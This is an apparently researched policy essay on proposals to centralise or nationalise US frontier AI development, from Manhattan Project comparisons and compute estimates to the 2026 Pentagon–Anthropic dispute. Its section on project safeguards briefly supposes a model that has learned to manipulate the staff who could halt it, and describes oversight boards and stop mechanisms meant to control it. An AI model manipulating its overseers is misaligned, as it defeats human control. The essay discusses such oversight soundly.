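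| Washington seriously debates an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Officials have restricted releases instead |
| The labs merge and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | This hasn't happened |
| An intelligence explosion is under way | 2028–29 | Too early to judge |

Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been better on technology than on politics. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which many readers found eccentric in 2024 and fewer do now. Mythos alarmed the US government, much as he expected, but the government left the three leading labs competing. He could reply that he predicted only heavy government involvement "in one form or another", which is loose enough that the events of June 2026 already satisfy it. His narrower forecast, that the labs would merge at a secure site, still has two years to come true.

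In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted for. The report defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what is usually called superintelligence. Its practical requests were more modest: multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a high priority rating for their supplies. It didn't ask Congress to merge the labs or forbid competitors, so the programme could have been a very large procurement scheme with several winners.

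Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that the report gave no specific funding plan. The politics were also unfavourable, since by February 2025 Congress and the new administration both wanted to beat China but preferred a light touch with the companies, according to Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Two years after the recommendation, there was no such programme. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who had supported the race, went on to the State Department, where he launched Pax Silica to work with allies on supply chains.

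### The Manhattan Project as a model

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion up to the end of 1945 and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. More than four-fifths of the money went to two industrial sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the physics laboratory people often associate with the project, received only about 4%. An AI project would probably have similar proportions, spending far more on chips, buildings and power stations than on its few hundred highly paid researchers.

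The army was in charge of the Manhattan Project but did little of the work. General Leslie Groves, who took command in September 1942, controlled the budget, land, security and schedule. Universities did the research. Chicago built the first reactor, Columbia and Berkeley developed ways to separate uranium isotopes, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos. Companies built and operated the factories. DuPont designed and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated plants at Oak Ridge. Groves had planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform, but several physicists objected and the scientists stayed civilians.

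This history is mixed evidence on whether bureaucracy slows research. Bureaucracy did slow the work before Groves took over. Aschenbrenner writes that after Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000, and that the responsible committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Leo Szilard thought official delays had set the project back at least a year. Under Groves, the project could claim scarce materials ahead of almost everyone else, and it pursued several enrichment methods at once because nobody knew which would work. Hanford's first reactor started up about a year after construction began.

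Groves also wanted each scientist to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on open discussion within Los Alamos, and the laboratory probably worked better for it. An AI project would face the same choice. It would also have a less definite goal than the bomb project, where the government could tell when it had succeeded. AI researchers learn a great deal from customers who use their models in unexpected ways, and a secret project would lose most of that.

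### Setting it up

The president could start a national project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept contracts and control the distribution of essential materials and services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that the government could use this second power to claim the chips, so that nobody else could train a frontier model even if the law still allowed it. Lawyers dispute whether the act goes that far without approval from Congress or the courts. A new statute would be legally safer, and the project would need Congress to fund it anyway.

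Congress usually appropriates money a year at a time, but a data centre takes several years to build and equip, so the Commission wanted multiyear contracting. It also wanted a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence supply system. Suppliers of transformers or chips would have to fill DX orders before ordinary military orders, which in turn take priority over commercial ones.

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and the government, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, rather than researchers on the army's payroll. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* describes the same plan as the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. Which description fits depends on whether a lab could refuse to join. Antitrust law normally restricts competitors from combining, but the Defense Production Act offers them a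 defence if they act under a government-approved voluntary agreement.

The contractor model has a weakness that Aschenbrenner half acknowledges. American companies make components for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. No such separation is available with AI, because whoever trains the model has the finished product. If private contractors do the training, the government has to control the room in which they do it. (Forcing an unwilling company into this arrangement is a matter for the takeover option.)

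The core researchers would work in a SCIF, a secure room for handling classified material, under surveillance and with less freedom to change jobs. Many would dislike this, and many of the best couldn't join because they aren't American citizens, and security clearances are normally limited to citizens. The Manhattan Project was more flexible: Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first reactor in December 1942, while Italy and the United States were at war. A national AI project could make similar exceptions, but each one would weaken the security that justifies the project.

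Excluding Chinese researchers from a US project also carries risks. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme. If a US project turned away hundreds of Chinese researchers, some would presumably take their expertise to China too.

The project would train its models in guarded data centres with their own power supply and no connection to outside networks. This would make remote theft much harder, but it would also prevent the project from selling access to its models. Private labs pay for part of their computing with revenue from customers, whereas taxpayers would have to pay for all of a secret project's computing until the government released something.

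In Aschenbrenner's plan, the president would be at the top of the project's chain of command. Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved this time, because even the vice president didn't know about the atomic bomb project, and he suggests that the Senate confirm key officials. Military uses would stay with the government, while companies would develop civilian products once the dangerous period had passed. His precedents are nuclear power and the Boeing 707, an airliner that drew on Boeing's work on military bombers.

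Civilian spin-offs can take a long time. The first American power station built only for civilian use began operating in 1957, fifteen years after Fermi's reactor, and private companies couldn't own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. Unlike nuclear power at that stage, AI already has civilian products on sale. The government would have to either let companies keep selling older models while it kept the newest, or take away tools that many businesses rely on. The first option is much more plausible, and it would leave the companies with experienced staff and a reason to catch up.

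A national project could include other democracies. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain for Google DeepMind's researchers, Japan and South Korea for chips, and other allies for their industry. He would offer all other countries a share of AI's peaceful benefits if they stayed out of the race to build it. He models the democratic alliance on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their atomic work and not to use the bomb without each other's consent.

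Britain's later experience is discouraging for allies. In 1946 Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets. The Quebec Agreement was secret, so most legislators did not know that the Act broke a promise. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An ally in Aschenbrenner's coalition would have less protection than a founder in MacAskill's project, which at least offers votes and kill switches. A prudent ally might therefore keep its own programme.

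### How large a training run could it afford?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the United States could do if it pooled private computing and spent as heavily as it had on earlier national projects. They were writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, or about $122 billion in a 2025-sized economy. NASA took about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme, which is $244 billion. Their calculation uses the NASA figure for three years running:

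0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

The first 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The bracket is the sum of three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. An H100 chip performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar of its price. The training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, with the chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed. The final 2 accounts for lower-precision arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

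A second method, which extrapolates Nvidia's sales and assumes that the project gets most of the country's chips, equivalent to 27 million H100s, gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of. It is also 200 times the level at which MacAskill's treaty would begin to restrict training.

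Berg and Ho were less worried about electricity than about a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips, and about the trial runs that engineers need before they can scale up safely. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could move the project to the front of the queue. Berg and Ho did not account for how buying so many chips would affect their price.

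The estimate assumed the project would happen rather than predicting it, and its date has slipped. If the spending began in 2027, the same formula with two more years of cheaper chips would give about 2 × 10²⁹ at the end of 2029. Epoch had already studied whether ordinary growth could reach 3 × 10²⁹ by the end of the decade. So Apollo-scale government spending might no longer take the United States further than its companies would have gone anyway.

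Private spending explains why. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* noted that Stargate alone, OpenAI's data-centre venture, had commitments of roughly $100 billion a year, close to the Manhattan Project's peak. At the start of 2026 Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect around $500 billion of capital spending between them that year. That total includes warehouses and data centres abroad, but it is about twice the budget in the formula and four times a Manhattan-sized one.

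This is a good answer to the claim that AI companies are short of money. It weakens the argument for pooling less, because the companies' chips are divided among competing labs and many are used to serve customers. Berg and Ho thought that consolidation alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing, equivalent to about a year of progress. The government could achieve that without outspending the companies, but only by taking chips from their present users. So the best case for a national project now depends on that year of progress and on security, rather than on the size of the federal budget.

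### Safeguards inside the project

A monopoly has no competitors who might notice its mistakes. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but sets out how to make such a project less dangerous.

Her most important proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power over the project. She takes the method of appointment from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three from one party. Unlike that board, which can only advise, hers would have to give its approval at four points: before the main training run, after it, before the project uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. Each time, the engineers would have to convince a supermajority of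 the board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to the government.

Between these points, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run through one designated contact, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who stopped the run would have to justify it to the auditors and risk monitors within about an hour, and the question would reach the board within a few more hours. Toyota similarly lets any worker stop a production line by pulling a cord. A spy could misuse this power, but senior staff could quickly end a groundless halt. The president could also order a stop, but a person inside the data centre would have to carry it out because the centre would be cut off from outside networks.

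Staff would also have to report problems quickly. Teams would report every quarter, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In CRITIC's first year, the time urgent messages took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with their superiors could appeal to a panel anonymously, through a representative.

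Some of the remaining safeguards would assign assessments to people whose interests are less likely to distort their judgement. Auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules, and a separate team with no say over whether to proceed would estimate the probability of catastrophe. Analysts tracking China's progress would also work outside the teams building the AI, because those teams have an incentive to exaggerate a rival's lead. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German progress had made them less careful.

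Another group, probably at a national laboratory, would develop ways to verify an international agreement to slow down. It could work with foreign researchers because its work would be less secret. The project would also limit how much AI could speed up its research. If AI made research thirty times faster, people might need to spend thirty times as many hours checking it.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for AI much more capable than today's. If the board followed its rules, it would therefore have to stop the project, perhaps for a long time, which she accepts. The safeguards would work best under a president who already wanted to be careful. A president who had founded the project to beat China might not accept a stop, and could look for a more cooperative board. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, her closest precedent for a board with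 binding powers, has members with fixed terms, yet President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the government to plan what to do if it succeeds in being first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists a separate challenge for a national project: turning a lead in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse would rule out gaining that advantage through violence or by sacrificing other countries' sovereignty, and concedes that it may be impossible within those limits. If so, she would have the project abandon the goal and turn to diplomacy, though rivals might act before it did.

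### The Genesis Mission

The US government has a large AI programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes its aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade.

The Genesis Mission's main product is a computing platform for scientists. The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories and 28 research facilities already shared a fast network, but people needed dozens of logins to use them. According to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026), the new system gives the sites a common login system and connects their computers, data and instruments. It also gives scientists access to commercial clouds and frontier models. The department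 had announced more than $320 million for the wider platform by early 2026, as Potomac Officers Club reported.

In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the Genesis Mission, and the Department of Energy chose the first 278 projects (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The mission's goals include a more reliable power grid, earlier detection of biological threats and faster design of weapons. By October there were 297 projects (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*). The larger second-phase awards announced that month came to $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

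Companies contribute to the Genesis Mission as partners. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, counted 11 firms behind the $2.4 billion, including Nvidia ($1 billion), AMD ($500 million) and OpenAI ($200 million). Anthropic and Google also joined. None of them gave the government command of a lab or stopped competing with the others.

The mission is also not trying to build AGI, and it could not monopolise the frontier while depending on models that anyone can download. In June 2026 its head, Darío Gil, included frontier models tailored to science among the measures of success, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). But by December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* reports, he had made clear that the laboratories would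 adapt existing models with their own data and knowledge rather than build leading models independently. He also estimated that, to keep costs down, about 75% of the laboratories' AI use, measured in tokens (the units of text or data that a model processes), would have to come from open models.

The funding supports the same conclusion, since the $5 billion in federal commitments would cover about two weeks of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Genesis is a national project for using AI in science, and it may be a very good one. It would also help a government that later wanted a national project to build transformative AI, because its network includes the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have cleared staff, guarded sites and long experience of running secret research through contractors. But the laboratories don't have the people who know how to train frontier models,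 or most of the chips, so the government would have to get those from the companies.

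## The case for a government takeover of a lab

A government that wants to control frontier AI could take over a company that already has the researchers, the chips and a working model, and save the years it would need to build its own laboratory. Advocates also argue that no company should be able to overrule an elected government on military matters, and that a technology which may put millions of people out of work shouldn't enrich only a company's shareholders. People call the remedies for both complaints "nationalisation", although they are very different.

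With a minority stake, the state owns some of a lab's shares and perhaps appoints a director, but the executives still run the company. Under compulsory direction, the owners keep their shares and the state orders the company to do particular work. In a full seizure, the state takes ownership and control of the company.

### Shares for the public

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of every large AI company. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that the companies built AI on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should benefit from the wealth it creates. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The bill would also require a company like Google to separate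 its AI business from the rest.

The shares would go into a fund that *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates would be worth about $7 trillion. A yearly payout of 5% would come to a little over $1,000 per American. Seven commissioners would vote the shares and could block decisions they thought harmful. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block any decision but would need other shareholders' support to pass one. This would make the plan much closer to a takeover than an ordinary minority stake is.

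The idea comes from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who propose in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that companies pay the tax in newly issued shares. The government would spend nothing and the companies would need no cash. But AI companies don't typically pay dividends, as Avi-Yonah (2026) points out in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise money. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake would shrink to about 30% in ten years. Avi-Yonah, a tax lawyer, cares more about control than revenue and would prefer a "golden share", which carries special rights over a company's decisions regardless of the size of the stake. The US government already has one in U.S. Steel.

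President Trump likes the idea of public stakes but wants companies to agree to them. In June 2026 he spoke of creating "almost a partnership with the American public" and planned to invite 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss it. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake in the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes both reports, which put the stake at about $42.6 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the same 5% for all the leading AI companies, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such deals bribes to stall regulation. That claim is hard to judge without knowing what the companies would get in return, and the lack of that information is a fair complaint about private bargaining.

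By December 2026 Sanders's bill had not become law, and as far as is publicly known the government owned no part of a frontier lab. *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that the government did own parts of 40 other companies, including 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel. Much of the $8.9 billion for the Intel shares came from grants the government had promised the company but not yet paid. No frontier lab has a similar grant to convert. In June it was unclear what legal mechanism either Trump or Sanders could use to take a stake, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

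### Orders and confiscation

Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, is the best-known advocate of compulsory direction. In February 2026 he threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model Claude without restrictions on military use. He argued that voters elect a commander-in-chief to decide, within the law, how the armed forces fight, and that nobody elected a software company's executives. Other suppliers don't get a veto over military operations, and he saw no reason an AI lab should.

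Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who covers national security, wants the government to seize AI labs outright and pay their owners nothing. He argued this in a column for the news site Zeteo on 30 October 2026, which he reprinted in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). He sees it as a question of sovereignty, because a handful of very rich men hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction, and people outside the labs can't tell whether it might kill everyone or whether such talk is a fraud to raise the share price.

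*How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, an earlier essay in Forever Wars, suggested waiting for the AI bubble to burst. The companies would then ask for public money on the grounds that national security depends on them, and the government could reply that anything so important shouldn't belong to them. This is a good answer to a company that uses that argument to ask for a bailout, but a profitable lab doesn't need a bailout.

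By December 2026 the government had not seized a lab or used the Defense Production Act to make one do military work. It had blocked releases, most notably in June, when it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, but the power to block releases does not let the government run a company.

### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, when the Korean War began. Title I gives the president powers over contracts and supplies that could be used to start a national project. Wilfully refusing an order under this title is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Title III lets the government lend, buy and subsidise to expand production. Title VII covers voluntary agreements and the collection of information. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results, as The Cairo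 Review notes.

None of these powers gives the government ownership of a company. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* traces some of the belief that the Act can "nationalize" industry to the COVID pandemic, when the mere mention of it alarmed people. The regulations under Title I also let a supplier reject an order if the government won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if it wants something the company doesn't supply. A lab could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and that a model without safeguards is a different product. The government would presumably answer that a usage policy is a restriction on the customer, not a term of sale. No court has settled this for AI. The same rules would make it hard for the government to force prices down to the nearly confiscatory level that Ackerman hoped for.

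Title II of the Act once allowed the president to requisition property, with compensation, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In April 1952 President Truman, facing a steel strike in wartime, ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman relied on his general powers as president rather than on a statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three that year, because only Congress could authorise such a seizure (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*).

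Courts have since relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, in which he argued that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who seized a lab by order alone would probably be in that position, since Congress has let the requisition power lapse. *Youngstown* doesn't stop Congress from passing a new law, and the Selective Service Act of 1948 is still in force. It lets the president order articles that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. A custom military model might conceivably count as such an article, but a model that a lab sells mainly to the public almost certainly wouldn't.

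Even with a statute, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. This is normally fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It is based on the owner's loss, not the property's value to the government, and owners often have to sue for it after the government has taken possession. Ackerman has suggested that packing the Supreme Court might remove *Youngstown* as an obstacle, but seizure without payment would also require the justices to set aside the Takings Clause.

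It is less clear whether the clause applies to Sanders's plan. Ilya Somin, a law professor, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that taking half of a company's stock is confiscation, whatever the bill calls it. Otherwise, he says, the government could take over a house by demanding a "tax" in land-use rights. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, and that stock, like shells, is an ordinary article of commerce. But Maryland asked for only a tenth of the empty shells and got no say in how the oyster packers ran their businesses. Sanders wants the votes as much as the money, so Somin's argument is probably stronger. A smaller tax in non-voting shares would be easier to defend.

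### What a $1 trillion lab would cost

OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning stock-market listings at about $1 trillion in 2026, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Suppose a lab at this valuation has a billion shares worth $1,000 each, and that issuing new shares doesn't change the company's total value.

| Measure | What the lab hands over | Loss to existing shareholders | What the government owes |
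|---|---|---|---|
| 5% gift | 52.6 million new shares | $50 billion | Nothing, if the gift is truly voluntary |
| 50% stock tax | 1 billion new shares | $500 billion | Nothing if it is a tax, $500 billion if it is a taking |
| Compulsory contract | Computing and staff time | Any profit on work it has to turn away | The price of the work |
| Full seizure | Everything | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

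The 5% gift takes 52.6 million shares rather than 50 million because the new shares must make up 5% of a total that includes them. Each old share falls from $1,000 to $950, compared with $500 under the stock tax. If a court ruled that the tax was a taking, the government would have to pay out as much as it had received, and the fund would have no free wealth to distribute.

A full seizure would cost about as much as the United States spends on defence in a year. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay $40 billion a year in interest. Taxpayers might profit if the lab stayed at the frontier and earned more than the interest, but they would lose heavily if its best people left.

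The price would depend heavily on timing. If the president threatened a seizure and the shares fell by half, the government might want to pay only $500 billion. Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own plan to take the property, but the two sides could argue for years about how much of the fall the threat caused. If the shares had already dropped 90% because investors lost faith in AI, the government would owe $100 billion. Ackerman's plan to wait for a crash therefore makes sense even if the government compensates shareholders, though a crash is also when the government would have the least reason to think the lab was valuable.

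### The wartime railways

The United States government has taken over an industry before. In December 1917, when loaded freight cars were jamming the yards behind the eastern ports, President Wilson took control of most of the country's railways. Congress had authorised this in a 1916 law on wartime transport. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the system as director general, mostly through experienced railway managers. He pooled equipment and terminals that the companies had kept for themselves, cut duplicate passenger services, and raised both wages and freight rates.

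The railway companies kept their shares, so the takeover was compulsory direction on a very large scale. In March 1918 Congress set each railway's compensation at an annual rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government promised to return the lines within 21 months of peace, and did so in March 1920, after losing roughly $1 billion. The unions wanted the government to keep the lines, but Congress refused.

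A government could take over an AI lab in much the same way, with a law passed in advance, independent managers, a fixed rent and a set date for returning the lab. But it would need a different formula for the rent, because frontier labs have spent far more than they have earned. Their average income over the past three years might be negative, while investors value them for what they may earn later. A rent that gave investors a 5% return on a $1 trillion valuation would be $50 billion a year.

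The railways were also easier to run than a lab would be. After the takeover, the same crews kept running the same trains, and the government wanted more of a well-understood service. A government that seizes a lab wants it to build a model that doesn't exist yet.

### What the state would acquire

A state could copy the weights in an afternoon, and it could occupy any data centre the lab owns. But most labs rent much of their computing from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By seizing a lab, the state would get its leases and also its bills. It could use Title I to claim the cloud companies' machines, but they would then have to cut off other customers. (Google DeepMind is an exception, because its parent company owns the data centres and designs the chips, but the state would have to cut it out of a much larger business.)

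The company would keep its customer contracts if the state took its shares, though many large customers could presumably cancel, and foreign governments might not want the Pentagon as a supplier. If the state took only the weights and buildings, it wouldn't get the contracts.

The pseudonymous blogger jhallard, who worked for a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, thinks a takeover would fail because the staff could resign (*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*). There is no reliable recipe for a frontier model. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of a few researchers, some of whom are rich enough not to need the job, and California doesn't enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. Meta spent tens of millions of dollars each on star researchers and still hadn't caught up with the leading labs when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

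In jhallard's scenario, the government first obtains a finished model, but three months later that model is no longer at the frontier. The government demands the next one, which refuses some military tasks because of its training. It then forces the lab to remove the refusals. The lab complies, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers leave, their teams reorganise, investors pay less for the shares, and the lab struggles to pay its computing bills. The government provides guarantees, takes seats on the board, and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

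The story is plausible, but each step depends on the lab needing people who can leave. jhallard concedes that the labs are trying to automate their own research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, whereas one with 15 executives and a largely automated research department resembles a defence contractor, which governments know how to deal with. A government might therefore get more by waiting. But by then the lab would also be far more powerful, and could be harder to coerce for other reasons.

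The scenario also covers only a slow dispute. The objection about staff is much weaker if a government seizes a lab to stop a dangerous training run. The state would need enough competent people to shut the system down safely and guard the weights, but it wouldn't matter whether the researchers stayed to produce a successor.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to change Anthropic's policy without owning any of the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

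That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, because it didn't believe Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably and thought existing law hadn't anticipated how much AI could do with data about Americans. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that it had until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created for products that an adversary might sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first treated Claude as too dangerous to use and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions.

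On the 27th Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that needed to phase it out up to six months. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation in March was narrower. In court, the Justice Department accepted that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Negotiations were still under way on 4 March, a day after the designation, when the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Anthropic that "we are very close here".

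The Pentagon had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for public criticism, which violates the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the company couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see what the Pentagon asked it. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

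On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude a security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the designations are legally separate, this one could stand alone, and the Pentagon's restrictions on Claude survived. The judges also disagreed about the Constitution. The appeals court found no constitutional violation by Hegseth, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

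The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that the August decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander may not want to find out during an operation that lawyers disagree about what "autonomous" means. That would justify choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't obviously justify telling thousands of other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

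The Pentagon tried to coerce Anthropic without taking it over, and mostly failed. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, the Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, and by April the NSA was reportedly deploying Mythos. The Pentagon did get a replacement, as OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. As long as several labs are close to the frontier, a government can usually find one that accepts its terms, so it has little need to seize one that refuses. The government would be in a much weaker position if the lab that refused were a year ahead of the rest.

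### What could lead to a seizure

The Cairo Review gives four possible triggers for a takeover. The first is a model with dangerous capabilities, which Mythos already resembled. The second is a loss of visibility. Officials might learn about a large training run or a jump in ability too late, or be unable to check it themselves, which could happen if a lab kept its best model for internal research. The third is military dependence. If commanders relied on a model for targeting or early warning, the state would demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. The fourth is a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough or evidence that a rival had put frontier models into its weapons.

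Military dependence seems to be the trigger most likely to lead to compulsory direction, because the state would want the model to keep running. If a lab hid a dangerous system, the state would have more reason to take over the whole lab. A Chinese breakthrough might discourage a takeover, since disrupting the leading American lab for six months could use up most of the American lead, which jhallard put at about seven months in early 2026.

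Ackerman and jhallard both expect that the government might also gain control of a lab in exchange for rescuing it from financial collapse, which is how it came to own most of General Motors in 2009. The owners of a bankrupt company have little to lose and may even welcome the offer, so most of the legal obstacles disappear.

The Cairo Review predicts soft nationalisation rather than outright seizure, because a seizure would raise disputes over compensation, liability and antitrust that nobody could settle quickly. But a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, so some people in Congress are at least planning for the possibility.

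### Thierer's objections

Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, rejects both "hard" nationalisation (his term for outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalisation (his term for arrangements that include equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships). He argues that competition shows which ideas work, while officials end up choosing winners and protecting them when the government owns part of an industry. His best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares in the United States. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter sent to reform the board, concluded that the airlines had captured it so thoroughly that it had to be abolished.

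Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public shareholdings in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. They say such holdings are normal in other rich countries, citing Volkswagen and Renault, and that by July the government's Intel shares were worth five times what it had paid. The carmakers are useful evidence against the claim that any public stake ruins a company. Intel's share price is weaker evidence, because it may have risen for other reasons. All three companies also differ from AI labs, whose main products become obsolete in months.

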